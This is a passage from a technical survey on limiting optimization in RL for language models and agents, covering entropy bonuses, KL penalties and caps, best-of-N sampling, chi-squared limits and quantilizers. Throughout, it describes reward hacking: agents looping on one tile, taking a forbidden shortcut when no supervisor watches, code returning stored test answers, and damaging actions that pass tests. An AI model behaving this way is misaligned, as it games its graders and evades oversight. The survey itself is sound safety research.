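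In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single tile. The two larger models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without training on the puzzle had a visible reward of about 24 and a hidden score of about 48. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The visible reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. The largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

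Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, and training reinforced that behavior before they had tried anything better. Prompting the models to look for less obvious routes delayed this but did not prevent it.

An entropy weight of 0.01 left the unsafe strategies in place. A weight of 0.1 made the output incoherent and sent the reward to large negative values. The researchers tried only these two weights, so one in between might have worked. In the math model, a weight of 0.005 caused an explosion, even though it is half the weight that had no effect here, so a safe setting from one system may not transfer to another.

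These runs also had a KL penalty of weight 0.01, so α = β for the weaker bonus, and flattening alone makes a behavior with probability 0.0001 about a hundred times as likely. The bonus had no visible effect partly because the reward was much stronger. With α + β = 0.02, one extra unit of reward multiplies an attempt's odds by e^50 at the optimum. The bonus also rewards variety in single tokens, while completing a lap requires the agent to stay on an unfamiliar route for many steps. With the stronger bonus, s is 1/11, and flattening would raise the same behavior's probability from 0.0001 to 0.3, but a reference that flat would also include a great deal of nonsense.

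A lack of exploration doesn't fully explain either puzzle. In Boat Race, completing laps earns about as much visible reward as stepping back and forth, so a model that discovered laps would gain little visible reward by switching. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away, so a model that discovered the safe route would still learn to prefer the shortcut. Only a change to the reward or a separate limit on crossing the tile could prevent that. Exploration could help more in Island Navigation, where most of the models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. The real goal earns far more visible reward, and one run of the largest model found it and scored close to the maximum. An engineer who finds an exploit can score an honest solution with the same grader. If the honest solution scores clearly higher than the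 exploit, exploration may help.

### Giving the bonus to a separate explorer

A bonus strong enough to uncover new solutions can also damage the model. The reward in a math run measures only math, so it doesn't show whether the model is losing other abilities. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) therefore give the bonus to a separate model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, starts an explorer and a student from the same model.

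The explorer's reward is

correctness + λ × novelty × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0),

with a further penalty for very long attempts. To measure novelty, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network from the explorer's internal activations. It predicts poorly on unfamiliar solutions, so its error serves as the novelty bonus. Paying the bonus for wrong answers as well made training unstable, because the explorer could earn it by producing novel garbage.

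A filter then keeps attempts that reach the correct final answer, finish within a length limit and contain no repetitive loops. It selects the shortest remaining attempt at each problem, up to 500 per round. The student learns to imitate these attempts, then trains by reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward. Several explorers can run in parallel, and the process can repeat with the student as the new starting point.

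Below are the average results on five math benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that includes Clip-Higher.

| Training | Solved in one try | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
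| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Except for the longer DAPO run, each method used 300 reinforcement learning updates, and Exploration-Distillation split its updates between the explorers and the student. Rewarding the trained model directly for novelty slightly lowered its math scores compared with plain DAPO. That model also scored modestly below the untrained one on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, a loss the student avoided. The gain within 64 tries matters most at a plateau, because it means the student can solve problems that the original model almost never solved.

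The filter accepts whatever the grader marks correct, so it is only as reliable as the grader. Math is fairly safe because the answers are known, but a correct answer can still follow from bad reasoning. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the novelty bonus typically made the explorers' reasoning less likely to support their final answers, although the effect was mild by the last round.

On the stuck repair task, the same design could do harm, because ten in eleven passing attempts there are exploits and the bonus would give extra reward to unfamiliar kinds of exploit. Keeping the shortest passing attempt could make this worse, since code that returns stored answers is often shorter than a repair. Lyu and colleagues planted an exploit in at most 4% of examples, which would be only 20 in a set of 500.

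The design also makes review easier, because the student learns from the explorers only through a small set of examples. People or a stronger grader can check 500 attempts before the student trains on them, while an ordinary run of 300 updates with 64 attempts each produces 19,200. But this review protects only the student; an explorer with access to real tools could do damage before anyone checks its work, so it needs an isolated environment.

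### How far entropy protects against a wrong reward

Entropy bonuses may also make a policy safer. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then placed an obstacle in its way. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle. When trained with an entropy bonus, it had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

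Their theorem also covers errors in the reward. When α = 1 and the policy gives every action a nonzero probability, expected reward plus entropy equals the policy's worst expected reward over a particular set of alternative reward functions. A policy that scores high on the entropy objective must therefore do well on every reward function in that set.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the result to KL penalties and corrected some odd conclusions about the set, including one that stronger regularization might reduce robustness. For a single decision, their result guarantees that

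E[r′] ≥ E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

for every true reward r′ that satisfies

sum over actions of π₀(a) × exp((r(a) − r′(a))/β) ≤ 1.

A pure entropy bonus is the special case where the reference gives every action the same probability and β is the entropy weight.

Suppose the grader gives a score of 1 to an exploit that is worth 0 and scores everything else correctly. If the exploit has probability f under the reference, the sum is 1 + f(exp(1/β) − 1). This is greater than 1 for any positive f, so the guarantee doesn't apply. When an exploit is overrated, the guarantee applies only if the grader also underrates enough other actions.

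We can recover a weaker guarantee by adding a constant to the true reward until it fits the condition, then subtracting the same constant from the result. The constant is

β × ln(1 + f(exp(1/β) − 1)).

With f = 0.001, the guarantee weakens by 0.002 when β is 1, by 0.31 when β is 0.1, and by 0.93 when β is 0.01. The reward for a pass is only 1, so the protection is strong when the penalty is very heavy (β = 1) and almost gone when β is 0.01. Slocum and colleagues say developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1 when they train models on human preferences.

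A pure entropy bonus gives a language model even less protection. A policy with 0.2 nats of entropy per token and 100,000 tokens to choose from is about 11.3 nats per token away from uniform, or 1,130 nats over a 100-token answer. Even an entropy weight of 0.001 subtracts 1.13 from a reward that can't exceed 1, so the bonus guarantees nothing.

The experiments also support only a limited form of robustness. When Eysenbach and Levine pushed the puck off course partway through the task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger disturbances. Their test of altered rewards used the worst case from the theorem's set, so it did not include an isolated exploit. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) comes closer to testing one, because it trained simulated control policies on an altered reward and tested them on the true one. In a running task, some entropy improved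 the result, but too much made it worse. In a pendulum-balancing task, the altered reward was still highest at the correct position, so it contained no exploit that beat the real solution.

An entropy bonus can still keep honest solutions available while the grader is wrong. On the stuck repair task, the best policy with only a KL penalty of weight 0.1 produces 9% honest fixes and 87% exploits. Adding an entropy bonus of the same weight raises honest fixes to 21% and lowers exploits to 65%. If an engineer then corrects the tests, a group of eight attempts has an 84% chance of containing an honest fix to reinforce, compared with 52% without the bonus. But if damaging actions fail the tests, the bonus also raises their frequency from about 1 in 25 million to 1 in 7,200.

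## Limiting distance with a KL budget

Entropy and novelty bonuses push a policy toward behavior it has rarely tried. A KL budget keeps the policy close to a reference policy, on the assumption that the grader is most reliable for the kinds of attempts people have already checked. Researchers use KL budgets in three ways, and only one firmly limits how far the policy can drift over a long training run.

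### A penalty, a cap and an update limit

A KL penalty reduces the reward by β times the policy's distance from a reference policy. A hard cap rules out every policy more than a set number of nats from the reference. An update limit restricts how far one training step can move the policy. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TRPO and PPO, two standard training algorithms, as methods that use update limits, also called trust regions.

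| Limit | Starting point for the distance | Does it bound total drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Reference policy | Only if the reward has a maximum, and then loosely |
| Hard cap | Reference policy | Yes |
| Update limit | Policy before the latest step | No |

Under a KL penalty, a policy can still move far from the reference if the reward is high enough. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for passing the tests, this policy is 2.3 nats from the reference on the ordinary repair task and 6.4 nats on the stuck one. The same penalty allows almost three times the distance on the stuck task, where most passes are exploits. Since the reward can't exceed 1, no policy more than 1/β = 10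 nats away can beat the reference after the penalty is subtracted. There is no such bound when the reward comes from a model with no maximum score.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) had trouble finding a KL penalty that worked. Once their agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was "swamped and ignored", and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They instead built a hard cap on the divergence into the network. Other developers approximate a cap by adjusting the penalty's weight, β, during training to keep the divergence near a target.

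PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping. Hao and colleagues describe the rule as follows: a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value under the previous policy. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a damaging action is a single token with a probability of one in a million. If each update raises that probability by 20%, the policy will take the action half the time after 72 updates. The KL divergences of the 72 steps add up to only about 0.06 nats, but the final policy is 6.2 nats from the original. Even the limit on a single step is loose, because tokens share parameters, so an update to one token can push another token's probability past its limit.

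### From tokens to whole attempts

A small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole attempt. At 0.005 nats per token, an attempt of 1,000 tokens can diverge from the reference by 5 nats.

To see what 5 nats permits, take an outcome that has probability c under the reference. Raising its probability to x requires a divergence of at least

x ln(x/c) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − c)).

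For the damaging action in the repair example, c is one in a million, and a cap of 5 nats allows x to reach 41%. Making the action certain takes ln(1/c), or 13.8 nats. A limit of 0.005 nats per token allows that much over about 2,760 tokens. Nothing in training favors using the budget this way unless damage raises the score, but the cap alone wouldn't prevent it.

### Doubling the number of attempts

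The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling comes from describing each answer by the share u of the reference policy's answers that score below it. If no two answers tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer, while for the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Ties make the divergence smaller than the formula's value. On the stuck repair task, where the tests only pass or fail an attempt, the divergence for 1,024 attempts is 4.0 nats rather than 5.9.

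Doubling N adds ln 2 − 1/(2N) nats of KL divergence, which is always less than 0.7. But it also doubles the upper bound on the probability of a rare outcome. If an outcome has probability c in a single answer, it appears among N answers with probability at most Nc, so best-of-N returns it with probability at most Nc. The table shows this bound for a one-in-a-million outcome and the highest probability that any policy with the same KL divergence could give it.

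| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Highest probability under best-of-N | Highest probability under any policy at this divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.0016% | 17% |
| 128 | 3.86 nats | 0.013% | 33% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 0.10% | 48% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 nats | 0.82% | 63% |

If an engineer doubles N at every stall, the divergence therefore rises in small, nearly equal steps while the bound on damage grows exponentially. The last two columns show that two methods with the same KL divergence can give very different protection. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely, while a KL cap limits only the average log-ratio, so a policy can use the whole budget on one outcome.

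When an agent acts on real systems, the attempts it discards can also cause damage. An attempt that deletes a folder does so whether or not the system later selects it, so if each of N attempts has probability c of causing damage, the expected number of damaging attempts is N × c. The KL divergence of the selected attempt does not account for damage from the discarded ones.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows as √N times the grader's typical error on the reference policy's answers, so doubling N multiplies it by about 1.41. They also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow this way.

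### Moving the reference

A KL penalty can slow training. In *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, the penalty reduced reward hacking but left the training score more than 10 points lower for the same amount of computation.

Instead of dropping the KL penalty, developers can move the reference model. ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), a 2025 method, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and resets the optimizer's internal state. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) attributes these resets to the fact that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, as the accumulated KL term comes to dominate the objective.

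*FABSVer* (2026) uses the same remedy for math models and describes it as "releasing the KL budget". Late in training, the reward was rising slowly and the divergence had almost stopped growing. The paper supports its diagnosis with an inequality:

E[r] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[exp(r)],

where E₀ is the average under the reference. If the divergence stops growing, so does this ceiling on the reward. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ceiling is at least 1 once the divergence reaches 1 nat, so it no longer restricts anything. A flat divergence may also just mean that the policy has stopped changing for some other reason.

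Resets weaken the protection. If training reaches the best policy in every round, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i rounds the policy is the same as if training had used a penalty of β/i toward the original reference. The results for the stuck repair task with β = 1 are as follows.

| Rounds completed | Attempts that pass | Distance from the original reference |
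|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 nats |
| 5 | 14% | 0.55 nats |
| 10 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

No round moves the policy more than 0.13 nats from its current reference, so a log of that distance would show only small values. Ten in eleven passes are still exploits. After ten rounds, the worst-case guarantee against a wrong reward is only as strong as it would be with β = 0.1.

The gains from resets are real but hard to isolate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved a model trained on human preferences to summarize posts, and that the reward model stayed more accurate on its outputs. Resets also beat a penalty that shrank as β/i, so the path that training takes seems to matter as well as its theoretical endpoint. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive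 Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in other languages, performance fell substantially when resets and the KL penalty were removed together, so the test doesn't show how much the resets contributed.

An engineer who resets the reference model during training can also keep a frozen copy of the original model and cap the distance from it. This cap limits total drift, while the moving reference keeps training steady. Without the cap, resetting in response to a stall increases optimization pressure on the grader when the grader may be least reliable.

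### When a few scores are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a tiny KL budget can allow an unlimited score when scores under the reference have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

The construction starts with a high threshold t. It raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t and scales down all other outcomes to make room. Since the favored outcomes each score more than t, they add at least about c to the average score. The divergence is roughly

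(c/t) × ln((c/t)/T(t)),

where T(t) is the original probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. With a light tail, it doesn't. The table uses c = 10, so the average score rises by about 10 or more in every row.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if T(t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if T(t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
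|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

"Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no real benefit. The new policy behaves almost exactly like the reference, so average true value hardly changes if true value has a light tail. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. The construction does not work for a score with a maximum, such as the share of tests passed.

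To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger of the two. The scores looked light-tailed, although one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but 16,000 samples are too few to show much about one-in-a-million outputs, and a better search might find higher scores.

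Light-tailed errors alone don't make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are also independent of true value. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline in their overoptimization experiments, where Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depended on quality. If a grader makes large errors only on mediocre answers, for example, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

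### When the reference is an imitator

The reference for a language model is usually a model trained to imitate human text. Cohen and colleagues argue that a language model can stay close to this reference and still behave very differently from the people the reference imitates.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain folder, while the imitator deletes it once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence of the person from the imitator, which training an imitator makes small, is 0.001 nats. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has infinite divergence from the person, even though its divergence from its reference, the imitator, is zero.

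The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and favors those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then follows a plan that maximizes reward. Data from before the event fits both equally well, as with the invented word "saferous". If the counterpart's program is 20 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^−20 times the weight of the original. An agent can then switch to the plan after the event while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it keeps acting. More training data doesn't lower this relative weight, though it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened.

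Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and received reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its KL divergence from the reference, Mixtral itself, had a hard cap of 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half a point. Once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no further divergence.

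With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat agent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count total divergence.

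The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't show that the best strategies for harder tasks are simple, which must also be true for the theorem to be alarming.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give deleting a folder probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If one of the hypotheses describes the person correctly, keeping the agent within a given distance of the imitator also keeps it within that distance of the person. No one yet knows how to compute a good version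 of this imitator for a large model, so they have no experiment to support the proposal.

### Charging more for rare behavior

A repair that developers can already use is to replace KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For a single decision,

χ² = E[π(x)/π₀(x)] − 1,

with the average taken over the new policy's choices. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly when a policy takes up a very rare action. The repair example shows the difference on the stuck task.

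| Change from the reference | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fix: from 1 in 10,000 to 10% | 0.60 nats | 100 |
| Damaging action: from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1% | 0.08 nats | 100 |

KL is far smaller for the second change, while χ² is the same for both. In general, a policy with divergence χ² can't give an outcome a probability above √(c(1 + χ²)), where c is the outcome's reference probability. A χ² limit of 100 holds the damaging action to at most about 1%, compared with the 41% that a cap of 5 nats allows. It also holds legitimate fixes to at most about 10%, because the formula doesn't account for whether a rare action is valuable or harmful.

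Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty to select answers without further training. They sample answers from the reference, give each the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), with λ set so that the average weight is one, and accept answers with probability proportional to their weights. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely, while a KL penalty with the same β could make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely. The two penalties have different units, so the same β doesn't set equally strict limits. But the χ² version is safe mainly because it changes so little. On the stuck task, it would raise the share of attempts that pass from 0.11% to only 1.2%.

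Adding more samples provably can't push the χ² method's performance below a fixed guarantee. On a set of school math problems, with up to 8,192 samples and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference. The χ² method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the χ² method 12.4%. The χ² method seems to help most when the reward model is weak, but many of the differences across the tests were too small to be statistically significant. The results also use the best β for each comparison.

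### Limiting the states an agent reaches

Small changes to individual actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a policy that controls a simulated patient's insulin. The grader also penalizes the cost of insulin, so the policy gives slightly less at each step. Each dose stays close to what the reference would give, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

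Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the policy's occupancy measure may move from the reference. This is the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters over time. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's score and the true reward under the reference. With gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (score gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

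If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the score gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. This bound can be negative, and it doesn't apply to a policy that reaches a situation the reference never reaches.

The formula implies more caution when a task is stuck. The correlation ρ between passing the tests and an honest fix is 0.99 on the ordinary repair task and 0.30 on the stuck task. The theorem's penalty is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so, relative to the spread of scores, it is about nine times as strong on the stuck task.

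The researchers tested these limits in simulations whose graders have known flaws. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for the best penalty strength they tried.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
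| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Every limit prevented the worst results. In the insulin task, almost all of the further gain came from limiting the situations reached, and switching from KL to χ² added little. The switch mattered more in the tomato task, where standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. In a test with chat responses, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, but runs varied enough that the difference may be due to chance. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

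Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, retested this method, which uses a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate how unusual each situation is. They found that the original procedure trained the discriminator too little, so policies still visited situations that the reference never reached. Training it longer reduced those visits substantially. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, they saw no such visits with any method, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

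They also trained policies against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. In the example above, their bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. These policies had the best worst-case scores, partly because the training maximized that measure, and remained competitive on the actual true reward. In the evaluation, they excluded runs that entered a situation the reference never enters, and separately reported how often this happened. A policy can therefore have a good worst-case score and still sometimes enter situations where the guarantee doesn't apply.

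### Limits that don't use distance

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent reward hacking without holding the policy near a reference. They found that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs that developed exploits than in clean runs, and they restricted updates to directions seen in clean training. This delayed exploits on math problems, but the method requires an example of clean training to copy.

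Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize large gradients, which steers training toward solutions whose score changes little when the model changes slightly. In one run, a small model's gradients grew sharply as it learned to fool the language model that judged its math answers. The gradient penalty prevented this, and it worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory covers only exploits that depend on a sharp peak in the score. It gives no reason to expect the penalty to stop an exploit that earns the same high score across many small variations, as a program that returns stored test answers might.

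## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better familiar actions

A KL cap limits an average, so a policy can use all the allowed divergence on one rare, harmful action. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

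A quantilizer ranks the actions that the reference policy might take by expected score and keeps the best-scoring fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference policy. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1%. With q = 1, it copies the reference policy, and as q approaches zero, it tends towards picking the best action that the reference policy could take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes this as a precise form of satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

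### The bound and its proof

Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Now let C(a) be any cost that is never negative. Its average under the quantilizer is

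Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ π₀(a)·C(a)/q = (average cost under the reference policy)/q.

The proof assumes nothing about C except that it is never negative, so the bound also covers harms nobody has thought of. In the repair example, the reference policy takes a damaging action once in a million attempts, so the chance of damage is at most 1 in 10,000 with q = 0.01 and 1 in 1,000 with q = 0.001.

Of all the policies that keep the bound for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest average score. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, a cost that falls only on that action breaks the bound. A policy that keeps the bound for every possible cost must therefore keep every action within the factor 1/q. Within that limit, a policy gets the highest average score by giving the best actions as much extra probability as it can, as the quantilizer does.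 *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also sets out Taylor's result that a policy has no guarantee if it takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

Best-of-100 sampling has the same 0.01% limit on damage as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but its average score can't be higher than the quantilizer's.

An engineer can build a quantilizer by drawing N attempts and picking one at random from the best m. The sample contains N·π₀(a) copies of attempt a on average, and each copy is selected with probability at most 1/m, so the bound holds with q = m/N. But the bound covers only the selected attempt, so all N should run in an isolated environment.

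### Why a quantilizer gets stuck

If only honest fixes pass the tests, the chance that the quantilizer picks one is p/q, or 100% if q is smaller than p.

| q | Honest fix, ordinary task | Honest fix, stuck task | Limit on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

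On the stuck task, honest fixes are so rare that most of the top 1% of actions are failures, so the quantilizer usually picks a failure. Making q ten times smaller makes a fix ten times as likely, but it also raises the limit on damage tenfold. The limit therefore stays at one damaging action per 100 fixes until q reaches p. Below p, a smaller q increases the risk of damage without making a fix more likely.

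Running the quantilizer 100 times with q = 0.01 produces one fix on average, with the same limit on expected damage as a single run with q = 0.0001. Lowering q means fewer attempts per fix, but the limit on expected damage per fix stays the same. If a fix is worth V and damage does harm H, the guaranteed average value is (pV − cH)/q for any q of at least p. This is positive only if H/V is below p/c, which is 100 on the stuck task and 100,000 on the ordinary one. So if H is 1,000 times V, lowering q makes sense on the ordinary task but not on the stuck one.

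Exploits can also pass real tests. With q = 0.01 on the stuck task, the quantilizer picks an honest fix 1% of the time, an exploit 10% of the time and a failure 89% of the time. With q = 0.001, more attempts pass than fit in the top fraction, and they all have the same score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilization so that such ties are split in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities, which gives 9% honest fixes and 91% exploits.

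The pass rate has risen from 11% to 100%, but the share of passes that are honest is still 9%. Demski and Garrabrant warn about adjustments like this, which seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Choosing among corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when random choice protects against a faulty grader. In its model, an agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state it visits. Most rewards are accurate, but a few are corrupt. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's sensor and produce the maximum reward.

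If any reward could be wrong in any way, no agent can do well in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a fraction x of the states are corrupt and that good states are plentiful, with at least half of all states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there. A maximizer can still end up with almost nothing, because the state that looks best may be corrupt. An agent that treats the rewards it observes only as evidence about the true ones can fail in the same way.

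Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. At least a share 1 − δ of all states qualifies, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most x/(1 − δ). The average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)).

This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √x, where it equals (1 − √x)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent earns at least about 0.94.

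But this result doesn't apply at a plateau, because good outcomes are rare there. The researchers' experiments show how much the number of good options matters. A small grid contained one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
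|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard maximizer) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so they should give the same results. A fair draw would average 0.45 with one good tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four good tiles are close to these averages, but with one good tile and a high threshold, the agent almost always ended up on the corrupt tile. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the difference. The quantilizing agents' results also varied widely from run to run.

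Softmax also chooses at random, giving each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. The best policy under an entropy bonus does the same. To show why this kind of randomness isn't enough, Everitt and colleagues imagine one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Choosing randomly among the actions usually leads to the corrupt state, while choosing randomly between the two states avoids it half the time.

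Many small variations of one exploit can fill a quantilizer's top fraction. An engineer could group attempts by approach and draw a group first. But giving each group equal odds would break the 1/q bound, because a group that the reference policy almost never produces would become as likely as any other. Everitt and colleagues also define a more general agent that picks at random among policies that earn their reward in different states. They offer it only as theory, because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

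A quantilizer is more likely to work when intended solutions score almost as high as exploits. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored only about 20% more than winning the race. By one estimate, a quantilizer could accept a score about 20% lower and choose among many ways of winning.

They leave open how an agent could adapt δ as it learns, which is the problem an engineer faces when a search stalls. If a rule lowers q after failures, the cost bound for each choice still holds with the smallest q the rule allows.

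### Whether the reference policy is safe

The bound is useful only if the reference policy is harmless and people have good evidence that it is. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a trusted policy would come from and how anyone would estimate its errors. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them.

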